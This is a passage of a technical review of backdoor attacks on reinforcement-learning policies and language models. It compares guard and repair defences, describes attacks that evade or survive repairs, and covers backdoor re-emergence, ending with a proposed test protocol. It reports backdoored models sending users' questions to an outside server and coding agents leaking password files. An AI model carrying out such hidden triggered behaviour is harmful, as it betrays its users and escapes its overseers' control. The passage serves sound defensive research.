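*BehaviorGuard* and *Plan2Cleanse* argue for leaving the weights alone. Many users can't repair a policy because the vendor only lets them query it, or because retraining a large model costs too much. Yu and colleagues add that BIRD and SHINE have to identify the trigger, which some attacks make difficult. BehaviorGuard needs only a record of how the policy normally distributes its actions. *Plan2Cleanse* mainly argues that a defence which acts only after detecting a trigger leaves ordinary play unchanged. In its Atari tests, clean returns were identical with and without the defence.

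State projection avoids retraining but can still reduce clean performance. In *BIRD*'s tests it cut the clean return in Breakout from 298 to 142. It alters every observation, including clean ones, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it distorts many of them. Results for the same game vary widely. *Plan2Cleanse* found that clean performance fell by 6 per cent, while Yuan and colleagues measured a score of 2.5 with the trigger present, compared with 16.4 for the undefended policy. All three papers propose competing methods, and Yuan and colleagues say they tried several settings and reported the best.

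BehaviorGuard reduced clean performance little or not at all, and in Pong it raised the clean return from 16.9 to 18.5. The increase is odd, since BehaviorGuard should rarely act when there is no trigger. When it does act, it substitutes the most common action at the same step number in earlier clean games, whatever the current state. That may work in Atari games that unfold in much the same way each time, but it would work poorly for driving a car. Yu and colleagues accept that the method may need recalibrating for new opponents or an updated policy.

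Guards also add computing time whenever the policy runs. BehaviorGuard takes 61 minutes less to prepare than BIRD but adds about 2.5 minutes per 1,000 episodes, so BIRD takes less total time after about 25,000 episodes. Plan2Cleanse exceeds BIRD's computation much sooner because it simulates possible futures before replacing an action, using 1,000 simulated steps per replacement in Pong and 600 in Breakout. BIRD's budget in that comparison was about 30,000 steps in Pong and 50,000 in Breakout, equal to 30 and 83 replacements. Given how often the trigger appeared, Plan2Cleanse would use that many simulated steps in about 120 steps of play in Pong and 420 in Breakout, which is less than one Breakout game.

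Planning also requires a simulator that can start from the current state and run fast enough. In a simulated mobile network, each decision took 26 milliseconds, well within the time allowed. A humanoid robot needs 2,000 simulated steps per decision, which may take too long for real-time control.

Neither Plan2Cleanse nor PolicyCleanse consistently gives better play under the trigger. In Run to Goal with humanoids, Plan2Cleanse raised the win rate from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent, while PolicyCleanse reached 39.7. With ants, PolicyCleanse did better, at 40.3 per cent against 31.3 for Plan2Cleanse.

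A repair stays with the policy when someone copies it or runs it without the guard. Repair is therefore the better choice for long-term use if the defender can change the weights and has a good restored trigger. A guard is the only option when the defender can't change the weights, and it can also protect a policy during the hours a repair takes.

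## Backdoors that a repair misses

A backdoor survives a repair if the policy behaves well with the restored trigger but still misbehaves with another. The most familiar cause is a restored trigger that doesn't exactly match the original. Other backdoors survive because they violate one of the repair's assumptions about the number of triggers, their form, the reward or the training software.

### A second backdoor

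Chen and colleagues (BIRD) and Yuan and colleagues (SHINE) both assume that the attacker planted only one backdoor. Neither SHINE's experiments nor BIRD's main experiments include a policy with two backdoors, so the best guide to what the repairs would do to such a policy is how they work.

Suppose the policy in the one-state game has two triggers, a left patch and a right patch, each with a weight of −6.8. The defender restores the left patch and retrains with it. The right patch never appears during retraining, so its weight receives no gradient, as in clean fine-tuning. The second backdoor can weaken only if retraining increases w, the weight that both backdoors share with ordinary play. Without a KL constraint, w rises from 2.2 to 5.6, and the policy then moves up on 23 per cent of screens with the right patch. A KL constraint protects clean play but also limits the increase in w. With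 the divergence capped at 0.01, w stops at 2.7 and the policy moves up on less than 2 per cent of those screens.

BIRD's neuron reset might disable both backdoors if they work through the same neurons. They seem more likely to share neurons when both triggers cause the same action.

In SHINE's setting, the attacker might show both triggers during retraining. The actual reward would then discourage the policy's responses to both, but SHINE would detect only the restored trigger. It would treat screens with the other trigger as clean and keep the policy close to its old action on them. If the attacker has never used one of the triggers, SHINE has no failed episodes to learn it from.

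One remedy is to search again after each repair. BIRD searches for triggers with high value estimates, and retraining under the actual reward should lower the estimate for the left-hand patch but not for the right-hand one. A new search would therefore be more likely to find the right-hand patch.

### Triggers that move

SHINE also assumes that a trigger patch keeps the same shape and position, and it fits a single mask to all the suspicious moments. Both teams tried to defeat their own methods with a moving patch, but they couldn't plant a strong backdoor that way. In Space Invaders, Chen and colleagues' patch, which changed shape and position, lowered the return from 580 to 510 in an untargeted attack and to 445 in a targeted one, whereas a fixed patch had lowered it to 19. In Pong, Yuan and colleagues reduced the score by 1.2 per cent with an untargeted attack and 30.3 per cent with a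 targeted one.

A moving patch may be hard to learn because the policy gets few examples of it in any one place. A 3×3 patch fits in 6,724 places on an 84×84-pixel screen, a common size for Atari policies. If an attacker poisons 20,000 states, as Kiourti and colleagues did, the policy sees the patch about three times in each place. Image networks can apply some of what they learn at one position to others, but evidently not enough to make up for so few examples.

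The BIRD and SHINE papers both describe how their methods could handle a stronger attack. BIRD's search can already produce a different trigger for each state. SHINE could fit a separate mask to each suspicious state, find the pattern the masks share, and look for it across the whole screen. Neither team had a successful moving trigger to test this on.

Yu and colleagues came closer in 2026 with a trigger that makes the policy misbehave after a patch moves clockwise through the four corners of the screen over four steps. BIRD's recovery rate was 74 per cent against this attack, compared with 88 per cent against ordinary attacks. SHINE's rate also fell, but only by about as much as its results varied. Yu and colleagues don't report how much this trigger lowered the return. Their figures for ordinary attacks are suspiciously close to the published ones, so the new figures need independent confirmation.

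This trigger may also amount to a fixed pattern, even though the patch moves at each step. Atari policies usually receive the last four frames together. If these policies did, the observation after the fourth step contained all four patches, always in the same places. A patch that appears at random positions would be a harder test.

### Triggers made of ordinary scenery

In-distribution triggers are arrangements of things that already occur in the environment, and an attacker can set one up without tampering with the policy's sensors. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four environments, three of which had in-distribution triggers. In the fourth, LavaWorld, the trigger changes the scale of every number in the observation.

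In Randomized LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid with ten lava squares in random places, and the trigger is a cross of five lava squares. The selected backdoored policies reached the goal in nearly every ordinary episode. In 93 per cent of triggered episodes, they walked into the cross, as the attacker intended. But most training runs failed to reach the required performance, so this kind of backdoor seems harder to plant.

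Policies without a backdoor also scored 23 to 25 per cent on the attacker's measure, probably because normal behaviour counts towards the score if the agent never sees the cross. A complete repair would therefore leave a score of about a quarter, not zero.

The assumption that a repaired policy should ignore the trigger is wrong for the lava cross, because the agent has to see the lava to avoid it. Suppose the defender removes the cross from the agent's view, records the policy's actions and uses them as labels, as in *TMT*'s repair. The policy would learn to walk across the lava as if it were empty floor. Masking the trigger during retraining would hide the same hazard. Pruning the neurons that respond to the cross might also remove the agent's ability to recognise lava. Retraining on the actual reward is safer because an agent that enters lava never gets the reward for reaching the goal.

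In Colorful Memory, the agent must remember an object and later choose the matching one. The trigger is a pattern of wall colours that makes the agent choose the wrong object. Wall colours don't matter to the task, so here the policy should ignore the trigger, but it is difficult to restore the policy so that it does.

Ashcraft and colleagues found that their backdoored policies often misbehaved when the walls merely resembled the trigger. They made the response more precise by also training the policies on near misses and rewarding normal behaviour in those cases. A reconstructed trigger with one wrong colour might then cause no misbehaviour, so retraining with it would have nothing to correct.

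SHINE might also discard the real trigger for being too large. It filters out candidate triggers that cover more than a set share of the observation, such as 5 per cent. The main wall trigger uses nine of the observation's 147 numbers, or 6 per cent.

Colorful Memory could help show why clean fine-tuning has had such mixed results. One version of the trigger uses three wall squares, each with six possible colours, so it appears by chance about once in every 216 ordinary episodes. The nine-square version appears about once in 10 million. If backdoors weaken because their triggers overlap with ordinary experience, clean fine-tuning should weaken the three-square backdoor much more than the nine-square one. The task would be the same in both cases, unlike in the earlier comparisons.

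A repair can work even when the trigger looks ordinary. Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE on in-distribution triggers in StarCraft, and it recovered most of the lost performance. They also tried a Pong patch made entirely of zero-valued pixels. SHINE normally masks a trigger by setting its pixels to zero, which would leave this patch unchanged, so they replaced the patch with blurred average pixels instead. The repaired policy scored 0.725 with the trigger present, almost the same as in the main test.

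Ordinary values can also make better triggers than extreme ones. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set one sensor reading to a fixed value as the trigger in four control tasks, and scored each attack from 0 to 1 by combining normal performance with attack success. Attacks using the median reading scored between 0.70 and 0.89, while those using the largest observed reading scored between 0.41 and 0.69.

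### Backdoors that leave the reward looking normal

An attacker can make the trigger harder to find by keeping the poisoned training rewards within the normal range. BIRD's search depends on unusually high poisoned rewards having raised the value estimates for triggered states, so without them those states may not stand out. The policy still fails when the trigger appears, so retraining with the actual reward can still correct it.

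Yu and colleagues found that BIRD recovered only 64 per cent against such an attack, a larger drop than the one caused by the patch that visited the four corners. SHINE's lower rate against this attack is harder to explain, because SHINE searches for episodes with low actual reward, and limiting the poisoned reward doesn't hide those.

Another kind of backdoor does not reduce the actual return. Suppose moving up and staying still both hit the ball back, and the trigger patch makes the policy stay still. Both actions earn +1, so every advantage is zero and retraining on the reward does not correct the policy. The recovery rate is undefined because the clean and triggered returns are equal.

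Yuan and colleagues consider an attack unsuccessful, and not very valuable to defend against, if it doesn't significantly reduce the total reward. This makes sense in a game where the score measures everything the player wants, but less sense for a robot rewarded for delivering parcels on time. A trigger could send the robot past a building that the attacker wants to film, without making any parcel late.

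Repairs that compare actions, such as *TMT*'s, can correct a backdoor that doesn't lower the reward, because they don't use the reward. The defender would still need to find the trigger without relying on a fall in reward. They could test the repair by measuring the attack success rate or the KL divergence between triggered and clean behaviour.

BIRD can also miss backdoors that do substantial damage. It detects a backdoor only if the restored trigger lowers the return by at least 90 per cent of the largest possible difference in that environment. A backdoor that lowers the return by half of that difference would count as harmless. Chen and colleagues recommend a more conservative threshold for policies that play less well to begin with.

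BIRD's detection test missed even some strong backdoors. In Space Invaders, Chen and colleagues tested it on five backdoored and five clean policies at a time. They report an F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, of 0.889 for 7×7 patches and for attacks that poisoned 40 per cent of states. With five policies of each kind, this score is possible only if BIRD missed one backdoored policy and raised no false alarms. In real use, the missed policy would not have been repaired.

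### Backdoors in the training software

Retraining can also fail because the training software is compromised. In TrojanentRL, one of two attacks in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, the attacker replaces the component that stores a policy's experience between updates. The replacement changes the reward when the trigger appears during training. The resulting policy has an ordinary backdoor in its weights, but a defender who discards those weights and trains a new policy with the same software can get the backdoor again.

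This breaks the assumption that retraining uses the actual reward. Trigger retraining might even strengthen the backdoor, because the defender shows the policy the trigger and the component then rewards the attacker's action. In the one-state game, moving down on a patched screen would earn +1 again.

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* concludes that TrojanentRL withstands every defence based on retraining or fine-tuning, including BIRD and SHINE, if the defender uses the same compromised code. This is plausible, but the paper didn't test TrojanentRL against any defence. The condition about the code is important because the compromised component affects only training, so a defender who repairs the policy with trustworthy software faces an ordinary backdoor. Comparing the rewards that the environment gives with those used in the update should also expose the tampering.

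A compromised training opponent can cause a similar problem. A user who retrains against the malicious opponent in Liu and colleagues' supply-chain attack would keep reinforcing the backdoor, even though every reward is real.

### Backdoors written into a finished policy

InfrectroRL, the other attack in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, changes the weights of a policy after training and needs no training data. The table gives results for both attacks over 150 episodes per game. Clean performance is relative to a policy without a backdoor, and return lost is the percentage by which the return falls when the trigger appears.

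| Game | TrojanentRL: clean performance | Return lost | Attack success | InfrectroRL: clean performance | Return lost | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Breakout | 98% | 41% | 30% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | 90% | 71% | 31% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 98% | 78% | 23% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 76% | 99% | 97% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
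| Beam Rider | 91% | 92% | 100% | 94% | 76% | 100% |

The paper reports tests of BIRD and SHINE against InfrectroRL in three of these games, and against the TrojDRL attack of Kiourti and colleagues for comparison. The next table gives the average return after each defence.

| Defence and attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE, TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330 | 545 |
| SHINE, InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190 |
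| BIRD, TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275 | 548 |
| BIRD, InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 264 |

SHINE and BIRD both worked against TrojDRL but failed against InfrectroRL. In Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21, the repaired policies still lost almost every point. The paper does not report returns with the trigger present before repair, but they can be roughly estimated for Space Invaders. An ordinary policy scores about 600, and InfrectroRL lowers this by 73 per cent, to about 160. The recovery rate would then be about 7 per cent for SHINE and about 24 per cent for BIRD.

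The TrojDRL results also help show whether other researchers can reproduce these repairs. BIRD's returns in Breakout and Space Invaders are close to the 269 and 543 that Chen and colleagues published. SHINE also worked well against TrojDRL, which casts doubt on the failed attempt to reproduce it in *Plan2Cleanse*.

BIRD may have failed because it assumes that the attack also poisoned the value network. Changing a policy's weights after training may not affect its value estimates, in which case they contain no trace of the backdoor for BIRD's search to detect. SHINE's failure is more surprising, because the method looks for the trigger in episodes that the policy actually lost.

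The retraining step may be the cause. InfrectroRL's attack success is so close to 100 per cent that the policy may almost never try another action when the trigger is present. In the one-state game, a policy that starts by moving up on 0.01 per cent of patched screens instead of 1 per cent needs about 90 times as many trigger retraining updates to reach 50 per cent. Imitation doesn't have this slow start, so relabelling might work better. Giving BIRD and SHINE the true trigger would show whether the search or the retraining failed.

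*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* also uses its pruning theorem to limit how much clean performance the attack can cost, since an inactive backdoor path has the same effect on clean return as pruning that path:

difference in clean return ≤ 2 × r_max × [γ × δ ÷ (1 − γ)² + B ÷ (σ × (1 − γ))]

Here r_max is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor, and δ measures how differently the two policies move between states. B measures the size of the removed weights, and σ is the amount of randomness in the policy's actions.

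The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, two returns can't differ by more than 100, but the bound exceeds 100 if B is more than half of σ or δ is more than about 0.005. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and continuous actions, so it doesn't apply to the Atari policies in the tables. Its proof also removes all the connections from one input instead of pruning the neurons on a path. In the measured results, which are better evidence, clean performance fell by 15 per cent in Q\*bert and 13 per cent in Seaquest.

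The equivalence with a pruned policy is more useful to a defender. If the backdoor's neurons are inactive on clean inputs, removing them doesn't reduce clean return any further. Fine-pruning therefore looks like a promising repair for InfrectroRL, but the paper didn't test it. The defender would still have to avoid removing neurons that are inactive only because the situation they handle is rare.

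## Whether a removed backdoor can return

If a policy earns a good return with the trigger present right after a repair, it has stopped responding to the trigger, but the repair may have only suppressed the response rather than erased it from the weights. Further training can then bring the backdoor back, which is called re-emergence. This differs from TrojanentRL in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, where the backdoor survives retraining because compromised software puts it into every new policy. It also differs from *UBA-ORL*, where deleting records exposes a backdoor that nobody had repaired.

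### Two repaired policies that behave alike

Suppose the trigger in the one-state game acts through a single neuron. Its incoming weight a sets how strongly it responds to the patch, and its outgoing weight b sets how that response changes the score for moving up. The score on a patched screen is then 2.2 + a × b. With a = 3.4 and b = −2, the patch lowers the score by 6.8, as in earlier examples.

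One repair sets b to zero and leaves a unchanged. Another sets b to zero and resets a to its small starting value of 0.1. Both repaired policies move up 90 per cent of the time, with or without the patch, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

We now train both policies to imitate "down" on patched screens, with a step size of 0.1 and the clean score held at 2.2. Each update changes b by −0.1 × p × a and a by −0.1 × p × b, where p is the probability of moving up. The table shows how often each policy moves down when the patch is on the screen.

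| Updates | Only b set to zero | Both weights returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 10% |
| 10 | 91% | 10% |
| 42 | 98% | 53% |

The first policy still has a strong patch detector, so training only has to reconnect it. The second has to build a detector from scratch, like a policy that never had a backdoor, but with enough updates it learns the backdoor too. Relearning is therefore evidence of suppression only if it happens faster than in a policy that never had a backdoor.

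Training without the patch changes neither policy, because the neuron stays inactive. But it can bring back a backdoor that was suppressed in another way. In the earlier example of trigger retraining without a KL constraint, half of the trigger's weight remained (v = −3.4), offset by a rise in w from 2.2 to 5.6. In a real game, other states also use w. If later training on those states returns w to 2.2, the patched score falls to −1.2 and the policy moves up on only 23 per cent of patched screens, even without further exposure to the trigger.

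### Retuning repaired classifiers

Two studies from 2024 tested whether a removed backdoor can return in image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored networks and then retuned them for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Between 1 and 10 of those images, depending on the attack, carried the true trigger and the attacker's label.

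They compared five published defences with "exact purification", which trains the network on images that contain the true trigger but have the correct labels. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over four attacks, for networks with 5 per cent of their original training data poisoned.

| Network | After repair | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
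| ANP (pruning) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU (fine-tuning) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF (restored trigger) | 1.5% | 92.1% |

The never-backdoored network makes this result convincing, because it shows that a network can't learn the backdoor from scratch with so few images. Min and colleagues kept the number small because a clean network would have started to learn the backdoor if they had used 10 images instead of 5, each carrying a simple patch.

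BTI-DBF and exact purification both train on triggered images, but BTI-DBF has to use a restored trigger rather than the exact one. This matters for policies because BIRD and PolicyCleanse also train on restored triggers. SHINE might do better in a retuning test because the true trigger appears in its operating environment, but this is a guess based on results from classifiers. Exact purification may also be incomplete, since Abad and colleagues found that networks retrained on the exact trigger still responded to other patterns. Retuning on the old trigger doesn't test for those responses.

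To find out why the backdoors came back so quickly, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored original. For the five defences, attack success had passed 20 per cent by the time the backdoored network made up a little more than half of the blend. After exact purification, it stayed low until that share exceeded 80 per cent. The researchers concluded that ordinary repairs leave a network's weights too close to those of the backdoored original.

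Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, deliberately makes the repair harder. At each step it moves the repaired weights partway back towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient there using restored triggers, and applies that gradient to the repaired weights. Retuning then raised attack success to only 4.6 per cent on average in the table's setting. Clean accuracy was about 2 points lower than before the repair. The defender needs only the backdoored weights and a restored trigger, so the method could be adapted to policies, though nobody seems to have tried it.

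Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the retuning test on ANP, BTI-DBF and a third defence, SAU. Attack success rose above 80 per cent in most cases. They also point out that Path-Aware Minimization gets its triggers from BTI-DBF, so it should perform poorly wherever BTI-DBF recovers them inaccurately.

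### Changed triggers

In the other 2024 study, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu changed the trigger rather than the repaired weights. They tested six defences against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. After two of the defences, the original trigger still worked 57 and 29 per cent of the time. After the other four, it worked 2 to 7 per cent of the time, but a slightly altered trigger worked much more often. Its success rate was 85 to 96 per cent when an attacker could use the network's weights to find it, and 43 to 75 per cent when the attacker could only query the network. Altered triggers also worked on two defended versions of CLIP, the image and caption model, with average success rates of 92 and 80 per cent.

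The same search also succeeded on networks that had never been backdoored, 61.7 per cent of the time on average against 79.3 per cent for defended ones, so these figures overstate how much of the backdoor survived. In the main CIFAR-10 setting the gap was only 9 points (85 against 94 per cent). On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images, it was 31 points, which is better evidence that part of the backdoor remained.

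Zhu, Liang and Wu also defined a "backdoor existence coefficient", which compares the activity of backdoor-related neurons before and after a defence, on a scale where the backdoored network scores 1 and a clean one scores 0. Many defended networks scored high even though the original trigger rarely worked. The score was notably high after FST, which reinitialises the final layers and so leaves a network much like the policy that kept its patch detector and lost only the outgoing weight. The researchers suggest that future defences should lower this coefficient as well as attack success. Adding random noise to each query instead worked poorly. With the most noise, accuracy after FST fell to 67 per cent and the altered trigger still worked 58 per cent of the time.

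Tests that only change the input can also miss what retraining would reveal. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a language model scored almost zero on unlearned material when tested with rewritten prompts and jailbreaks. Retraining brought the score back to 78.2, within 0.7 points of the original.

### Re-poisoning larger models

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports a re-poisoning test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Their repair method, OrthoPurify, briefly fine-tunes the original public weights on clean data, compares the resulting changes with those in the suspect model, and removes the directions of change that only the suspect model has.

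Yang and colleagues trained each repaired model on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. The attack success rate became high again with as few as 50 samples in models repaired by two pruning methods, fine-pruning and CLP, but rose much more slowly in those repaired by OrthoPurify. They plot these results without listing the values.

The comparison with CLP is weaker than it seems, because the two attacks tested still succeeded 60 and 51 per cent of the time after CLP, which left little for re-poisoning to restore. Fine-pruning had reduced them to 0.6 and 3.7 per cent, so the backdoor's return after fine-pruning is more informative. The test also didn't include a model that had never been backdoored, so it can't show whether OrthoPurify erased the backdoor or just removed more of it than pruning did.

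In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) include a never-backdoored base model as a control. They worked with language models whose backdoors sat in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that users can download separately. After one epoch of training on five poisoned samples, attack success returned to between 91.7 and 100 per cent for most repairs that edit the weights directly, while the base model stayed at zero. After the second epoch the base model also reached 100 per cent, so a two-epoch test would have shown no difference.

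The backdoor returned after several other repairs that remove directions, which suggests that OrthoPurify's durability doesn't extend to every method of this kind. Fu and Gao explain that these methods usually remove a direction from the adapter's output and leave the part that detects the trigger. Training then has a gradient along the missing direction from the first step. When they removed six directions from both the input and output sides, attack success stayed at zero after the first epoch.

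They also added weight directions from a harmless adapter to make the backdoor harder to learn in the second epoch. Attack success after that epoch was 25 per cent in a test with 12 prompts but 43 per cent in a test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, which shows how unreliable a very small test can be.

### When ordinary reinforcement learning brings a backdoor back

All these tests put poisoned samples back into training. A November 2026 study by Lai, Carlini and colleagues, *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, shows that a backdoor that rarely activates can become more active without them. They first fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, on data that included a few poisoned examples of sending a user's question to an outside server instead of answering it unaided. After this fine-tuning, the models did so only 0 to 0.2 per cent of the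 time.

Lai and colleagues then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions with the correct reward. Because the server returned right answers, the few responses that used it earned more reward than the model's own attempts, so training reinforced use of the server. Afterwards, the models used it on 40 to 98 per cent of training questions and 13 to 30 per cent of questions from datasets they had not trained on.

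A version with a trigger behaved similarly. On new questions with the trigger, Qwen3-8B's use of the server rose from about 1 to 30 per cent within 220 steps. It stayed at zero without the trigger.

This growth depends on several conditions:

- The hidden behaviour has to earn more reward than the alternatives. In one run, accuracy rose from 44 to 97 per cent as use of the server rose from 2 to 97 per cent.
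- The backdoor has to be strong enough at the start. A second Qwen3-8B model, made with a poisoning rate of only 2 per cent, never began to use the server over the same 600 steps.
- A trigger has to appear in the training questions often enough for the reward to act on it.

Reinforcement learning seems to change a backdoor's success rate very little if the hidden behaviour doesn't affect the reward. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made coding agents leak a file of passwords. Clean imitation training cut its success rate from 100 per cent to 8, 20 and 7 per cent in three models, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left it at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. With the trigger placed as early as possible, the rate in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but on 100 test cases that could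 be chance, and Zhan and colleagues call the cause unresolved.

Applying these results to repaired policies is inference, because they come from language models that nobody had repaired. Most backdoors in the BIRD, SHINE and PolicyCleanse tests make the policy lose, so later training under the actual reward should weaken them further if the trigger appears in it. The risk of a backdoor returning is greater when the attacker's action earns reward, as in the supply-chain attack by Liu and colleagues. The risk could also arise when a user gives the policy a new task with a different reward.

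A short check of a repair can end while the policy still looks repaired. Qwen3-8B never used the server in the first 144 steps of training but used it nearly every time by step 300. The one-state game gives the same pattern. If the attacker's action starts with a probability of 0.2 per cent and earns more than the alternative, plain policy-gradient training uses 79 per cent of the updates needed to reach 50 per cent just getting from 0.2 to 1 per cent.

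### The missing test on control policies

No published study seems to have retrained or re-poisoned a repaired control policy to see whether its backdoor returns. The experiments with BIRD, SHINE and PolicyCleanse measured triggered performance only soon after the repair, so their recovery rates don't show whether the repair erased the backdoor or only suppressed it.

BIRD's neuron reset should leave less of the backdoor behind than retraining alone, because it can remove the neurons that detect the patch, not just their connection to the action. But ANP also prunes neurons, and the backdoors it removed returned within five epochs.

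### Does a KL constraint make a return more likely?

Min and colleagues concluded that repairs fail because they stop too near the backdoored network. If so, the KL constraint in BIRD and SHINE might make failure more likely, because it holds the policy near its old behaviour on clean states.

Some results from language models support this worry. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) found that relearning recovered deleted keywords more than 70 per cent of the time after shallow unlearning, and less often the further the model had moved from the original. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, training on new tasks lowered a backdoor's success rate to 67 per cent and accuracy on the old task to 81 per cent. Mixing in clean examples of the old task raised accuracy to 88 per cent but also restored the backdoor's success rate to 100 per cent. The attacker had designed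 that trigger to survive clean training, so an ordinary backdoor might not recover this way.

The counterargument is that the constraint measures KL divergence, which compares actions, not weights. In the example with one neuron, both repairs have a KL divergence of zero from the backdoored policy on clean screens, but only one erases the backdoor. Exact purification also supports this argument, since it kept clean accuracy within about a point of the original and still resisted retuning.

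A constraint can even help by forcing the repair to change the weights that carry the backdoor. With the divergence capped at 0.01, w stops at 2.7, and v has to rise to −0.5 instead of −3.4 to give the same patched score. If later training returns w to 2.2, the constrained policy still moves up on 85 per cent of patched screens, compared with 23 per cent for the unconstrained one. This is consistent with the theory of Zhu, Wei and colleagues, who argue that a complete repair has to act on what the backdoor learned without disturbing the clean task.

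A KL constraint on truly clean states seems more likely to help than to harm, provided the restored trigger is accurate. This is an inference from toy examples, classifiers and language models. Yuan and colleagues repaired policies with caps of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, so a simple direct test would be to re-poison such policies and see whether tighter caps make the backdoor return sooner.

A KL penalty during later training is not a reliable safeguard. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a KL penalty of 0.04, and the backdoor grew anyway.

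### A test for re-emergence

The following protocol adapts the classifier and language-model tests to control policies. The thresholds are suggestions, and no one has yet validated them.

1. **Prepare the controls.** Train at least five never-backdoored policies with the same network design, task and clean return as the repaired ones. Put them through the same repair, because a reset or a constraint may itself change how fast a network learns. Keep the unrepaired backdoored policies for comparison.

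2. **Continue ordinary training.** Train every policy for as long as a user plausibly would, and measure clean return, triggered return and attack success at regular checkpoints. In one branch the trigger never appears. In another it appears occasionally under the actual reward, which would reveal a backdoor that pays. Use 1,000 games per measurement.

3. **Choose the dose on the controls.** On isolated copies, mix a few triggered states that favour the old backdoor action into ordinary training. Min and colleagues used less than 1 per cent of the original number of poisoned images. For the Atari attack by Kiourti and colleagues, which poisoned 20,000 states, that would mean fewer than 200. Find the largest dose that keeps attack success in the never-backdoored policies within 5 points of its starting value.

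4. **Give every policy the same dose.** Do this once straight after the repair and again after the ordinary training, and measure attack success at short intervals. Teach the old action by imitation as well as by poisoned reward. A well-repaired policy rarely tries that action, so a test with reward alone might measure how little it explores instead of what remains in its weights.

5. **Compare the speed of relearning.** If the repaired policies relearn the backdoor faster than the controls, by more than the spread between separately trained policies, the repair suppressed at least part of it. For an untargeted backdoor, compare the fall in triggered return instead.

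Researchers who planted the backdoor should use the true trigger throughout the test. A defender who has only the restored trigger can run the same steps, but a pass then applies only to that trigger. Both should delete the re-exposed copies afterward, since some will have working backdoors.
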